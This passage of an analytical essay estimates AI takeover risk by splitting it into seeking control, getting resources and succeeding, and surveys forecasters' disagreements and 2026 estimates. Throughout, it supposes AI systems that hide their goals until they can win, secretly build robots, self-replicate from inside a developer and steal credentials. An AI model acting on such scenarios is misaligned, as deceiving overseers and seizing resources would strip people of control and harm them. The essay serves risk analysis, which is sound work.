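| Who does the physical work | Mostly people | Machines |
| What is missing today | Authority over armed forces and essential services that people cannot take back | Robots that can run and repair the whole industrial chain, from mines to chip factories |
| What would show that it was getting closer | AI taking important actions without approval, and organisations losing the staff who could replace it | Power stations and factories running for years without people, including repairs |
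| Main sceptical argument | Steckler's, that armed forces will not hand over enough | Kaveh's, that materials and logistics take too long |

The limited skills and numbers of today's robots suggest that the independence threshold is a long way off. Even automated laboratories need people to restock them and step in when equipment fails. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could kill everyone in the next few years and survive.

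Robots matter less for the control threshold. Forethought's forecast begins with a period in which AI directs human workers. AI could bring average workers closer to the best ones, improve how companies are run and move more people into manual jobs. Forethought estimates that these changes together would increase physical output about tenfold without better robots. This may be too optimistic, since frontier models gave novices little help in the 2025 laboratory trial. But if the estimate is even partly right, an AI in control would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working.

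Workers could still strike against an AI that had crossed only the control threshold, but a strike might not stop it. Human rulers have stayed in power for decades even though workers could have stopped the country by staying at home, because organising millions of people is difficult and the first to refuse usually suffer most. Unlike those rulers, the AI might be able to read every message the organisers sent.

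An AI that wanted to become independent would have to build robots while it still needed people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI secretly controls one country and starts building robots there, probably including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. The AI would have to hide the project at first, when it would be most vulnerable, because other countries could attack it.

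An AI might not have to take that risk. Companies already want robots that can do any job a person can, and investors are paying them to develop these. An AI that controlled an important company or government could behave well and wait for people to finish building the robots.

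## How the premise changes estimates of risk

Whether an AI starts on an ordinary user's laptop or inside a developer, three things have to happen before it takes over. It has to seek control, get the resources it needs, and then succeed in using them. The chance of a takeover is therefore

P(seeks control) × P(gets the resources, if it seeks control) × P(succeeds, if it seeks control and gets the resources)

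The chatbot argument is about the middle term. Suppose a capable AI has a 20% chance of seeking control and, once it has enough resources, a 30% chance of succeeding. Someone who pictures it in a chat window might give it a 1% chance of getting those resources, while someone who pictures it at work inside a developer might say 50%. These numbers are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them. They give

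- from an ordinary user's position: 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0006, or 0.06%
- from inside a developer: 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

Moving the AI from the laptop to the developer makes a takeover fifty times as likely, although its goals and its skill at using resources stay the same.

The 50% may be far too high. A developer has chips, code and money, but a takeover would also require influence over armed forces, power grids and a great many people. Replacing the 50% with 5% lowers the result for the developer to 0.3%.

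Access alone can't make the risk high either. A person who thinks an AI has a 0.1% chance of seeking control would estimate a 0.015% risk of takeover by an AI inside a developer, a quarter of the figure for the laptop above. So someone can reject the chatbot argument completely and still think a takeover is very unlikely.

### Why the terms depend on one another

Estimating the three chances separately and then multiplying them can give a very inaccurate result, because each one changes what we should expect of the others.

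An AI that started in a chat window and got enough resources for a takeover must have fooled banks, cloud companies and police. It would probably be unusually good at deception, so its chance of completing the takeover might be 60% instead of 30%. That would double the overall takeover risk from 0.06% to 0.12%. An AI that got the same resources from its developer would not have demonstrated this skill.

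Access could also affect whether an AI seeks control at all. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario behave well until they have a realistic chance of winning. If he is right, people who test an AI while it has few resources could greatly underestimate how likely it would be to seek control once it had more.

Careful companies would lower the estimate by giving the widest access to the models that seemed most trustworthy. If their tests worked even moderately well, those models would be less likely than average to seek control. If this cut the first term from 20% to 5%, the developer's figure would fall from 3% to 0.75%. But the tests might also favour models that are good at hiding their goals.

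### Adding up the positions an AI might occupy

A company that trains a successful model runs copies of it in many places at once, so the total risk from the model is the sum of the risks from all its positions. The table adds two positions to the earlier pair, again with invented numbers. The escaped AI has a lower chance of success because developers would keep building better systems to use against it.

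| Position | Seeks control | Gets the resources | Succeeds | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users' products | 20% | 1% | 30% | 0.06% |
| Escaped, on rented machines | 20% | 5% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Inside a developer | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3.00% |
| Inside an army | 20% | 30% | 30% | 1.80% |
| Sum | | | | 4.96% |

The sum is slightly too high because it counts a future twice if the AI could have taken over from two positions. If the same model were in all four positions and sought control either everywhere or nowhere, the total would be about 4.7%.

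If a sceptic proved that no AI could ever take over from an ordinary user's position, the total risk in this example would fall from 4.96% to 4.90%, a relative reduction of about 1%.

The 0.06% figure for ordinary users has to cover all of them together. If it were the chance for each user, and each user's AI were an independent attempt, then 10,000 users would make a takeover almost certain. But most people use copies of a few models, so the attempts would be far from independent. For example, if one copy can't get past a bank's identity check, the others probably can't either.

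### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

Real forecasters disagree by more than the factor of fifty in the example. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why. The project brought together 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe very unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

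For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as they had at the start.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
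| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | 2450 | 2045 |

The project's organisers picked participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how divided forecasters are in general. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

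Both groups in the 2023 project expected AI to become very capable. "Powerful AI" meant AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and each group gave it about a 90% chance by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to four other expectations:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond humans in every relevant domain;
- how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction;
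- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI;
- how well society will respond to the danger.

Some sceptics argued that an AI would need strong physical capabilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. This is a much better version of the chatbot argument, because it concerns what the AI would lack rather than what a user can do with it. RAND later based its doubts about extinction on similar difficulties.

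The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap between the two groups' estimates. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics'. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people, which would not require finding survivors in remote places, the ratio was still 32.

Both forecasts are for existential catastrophe, not takeover. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year. An AI that ruled a large and prosperous human population would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast partly because they had come to think a takeover of some other kind was more likely. The sceptics may therefore think takeover is considerably more likely than 0.12%, though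 their forecast doesn't show that they do.

The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and they were more willing to follow a long argument to its conclusion. A sceptic who distrusts such arguments would give little weight to an estimate made by multiplying three invented probabilities.

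### A test that could narrow the gap

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This is close to asking whether an AI could start with very little and get what it needed.

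The organisers calculated that the answer would shrink the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%. This is an average over "yes" and "no", weighted by how likely the participants thought each answer was, so an unexpected answer could change minds more. To show how much a good question might matter, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and thinks a "yes" has a 20% chance. A "no" would lower this person's estimate to 0.41%. A "yes" would more than triple it, to 3.37%, which is still far below 20%.

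The evidence from 2026 suggests, but does not establish, that the answer is yes. Models have copied small open-weight models from machine to machine in Palisade's test network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acquired credentials and pooled compute. METR judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones. However, Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that current systems were not capable of causing humanity to lose control. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

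The exact wording of the test will matter a lot. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post thought one criterion was much harder than the rest for frontier models, because they need specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. An AI might then meet most of the criteria and still get a "no" overall.

The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. The break-in is a better demonstration than anything they could have seen in 2023, and it would be worth asking the same 22 people again. Years of progress without such abilities would have reassured the concerned group, but that now looks less likely.

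Even a clear "yes" on whether an AI can replicate on its own would mostly raise the estimate of risk from an escaped AI. An AI still running on its developer's computers doesn't need to replicate on its own, so it could fail the replication test and still be dangerous.

### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

Several well-known researchers gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) makes fun of the habit of making up a number and calling it the "probability of doom". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such an estimate is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are still useful because they show which event each person fears and where they think the AI would start.

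Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September he spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November lecture in Toronto in which Christiano, stressing that he was speaking as a private citizen, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thinks the risk is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and he hopes governments will reduce it by slowing development.

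Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition of takeover doesn't include this. The subtitle of Wells's article attributes to him the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than the quotations support. The closest quotation is that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, but the most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below 50%.

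On a podcast a week later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. This roughly fits the coin flip, since a constant risk of 21% a year would give a total risk of about 50% over three years.

He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Because the 10% also covers the possibility that developers slow down, it can't be divided by this figure to get a 30% chance of takeover given superintelligence.

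Christiano's scenario does not involve an ordinary user. In Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), rogue agents inside an AI company gain control of the company and copy themselves out. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. In the terms of the calculation, Christiano's AI starts inside a developer and has a good chance of getting everything else.

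Most of what changed the board member's mind concerns capability. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, and to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. As evidence about access, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and could have taken most of the companies' work on algorithms. If unsophisticated human intruders could do that, a capable AI that already worked there might do better, though stealing a company's research falls far short of controlling a government.

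Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Recent progress has evidently brought the expected date forward more than it has changed the account, and the later steps of that account have been tested much less than the early ones.

Evan Hubinger's September estimate is for a different event. He puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports that Hubinger considers the present risk low. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, explains that his main worry is superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement. Hubinger would therefore not dispute a user's finding that today's chatbot is harmless.

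Sceptics give fewer numbers. Yann LeCun told Axios that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", and Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their view. The best recent low figures come from an expert panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the panel thought a catastrophe involving AI had a 0.3% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050.

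| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next three years | About 50% if development goes as fast as possible |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Above 10% |
| Expert panel, cited in September 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | 0.3% |
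| Expert panel, cited in September 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | By 2050 | 2% |
| Sceptics' median, May 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse | By 2100 | 0.12% |

Christiano's 50% is about 170 times the panel's 0.3%, and the two estimates cover nearly the same years, but they are not directly comparable. Christiano's figure assumes that nobody slows down. A takeover might also leave people alive, and people could cause an AI-related catastrophe without any AI taking over. Even after allowing for these differences, the disagreement is very large.

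Estimates of different outcomes are easily confused. The Forecasting Research Institute describes Dario Amodei's 25% as an estimate of human extinction, whereas Axios describes his 10% to 25% as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. Answers to policy questions are an even weaker guide to how likely people think these outcomes are. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Someone who put the risk at 1% could want that, since even one of the 2023 sceptics called 1% "a high risk".

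Risk estimates can depend as much on whether the outcome is AI control or human extinction as on who makes the forecast. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff used historical comparisons, such as what happened to other species when humans arrived and how much of the world's wealth governments and companies control. These comparisons gave chances of human extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, while the share of humanity's current resources that AI might come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. The same rough method, applied by the same person, made AI control look much more likely than extinction, although a share of resources isn't a probability of takeover, and people might be happy for AI to manage some of them.

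None of these estimates isolates the effect of access. To do that, forecasters would have to estimate the likelihood of a takeover both with and without a given kind of access, such as armies letting AI command their drones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does something similar for capability, asking a group of AI models how the risk of catastrophe would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts like these among the remaining challenges.

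### What the forecasting record covers

Forecasters' recent record gives some reason to distrust low estimates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but what they predicted would happen in six months generally happened within six to 18 months.

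Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

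Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. For example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. This is a problem for sceptics, since hacking is one of the skills that would most help an AI get resources nobody had given it.

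Most of these forecasts were about capability, which a benchmark measures by giving the AI everything it needs for the task, so they are weaker evidence about access. A forecaster who underestimated how soon AI would solve hard mathematics hasn't necessarily underestimated how soon an army will put it in command of anything. Forecasts of AI's use and economic effects, which are closer to measuring access, had a mixed record. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. But they expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was already $100 billion in July.

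Revenue shows that customers are finding uses for AI, and some of those uses involve access to email, code and company accounts. But revenue doesn't measure how much authority customers have given AI, or whether they could take it back. A company that buys a million automated summaries could spend the same amount as one that lets an AI control its payments.

Faster progress could still raise the sceptics' estimates for this century without changing their view of access. They gave a 30% chance of very bad outcomes from AI over 1,000 years, spread fairly evenly. A perfectly even spread would put only about 2 percentage points before 2100. A sceptic who decided that AI would arrive centuries sooner than expected might have to move much of the remaining 28 points earlier, unless society also learned to handle AI sooner.

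### How each side misjudges access

People who judge the risk by their own chatbot treat the smallest figure in the table of positions as the total. They may be right that it couldn't help them rent a data centre or recruit an army. But they would also have to make the case that the risk is low for an AI inside a developer or an army, where somebody else has already paid for the resources. Narayanan and Kapoor try to do this by arguing that institutions would keep control of what they own. If they are right, the estimate is lower for every position.

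People who worry about takeover tend to make the opposite mistake, by treating a possible route to resources as a likely one. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he warned that AI would soon be able to "acquire real power and resources", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A short public statement can't explain every step, but longer accounts often move just as quickly from what an AI could do to what it would have. The Hugging Face agents stole credentials within days. That is good evidence that agents can do this, but much weaker evidence that they could get money, loyal helpers or weapons, which different people guard in different ways.

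A route can be unlikely to work even if each step is likely to succeed. If an AI must complete five steps and has an 80% chance at each, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The usual reply is that an AI would need only one route to power and might have many. Three independent routes with a 33% chance each would give it about a 70% chance of completing at least one. But routes to power are rarely independent. If all of them required the AI to stay hidden from its developer for a year, and it had a 30% chance of doing so, its overall chance could not exceed 30%, however many routes it had.
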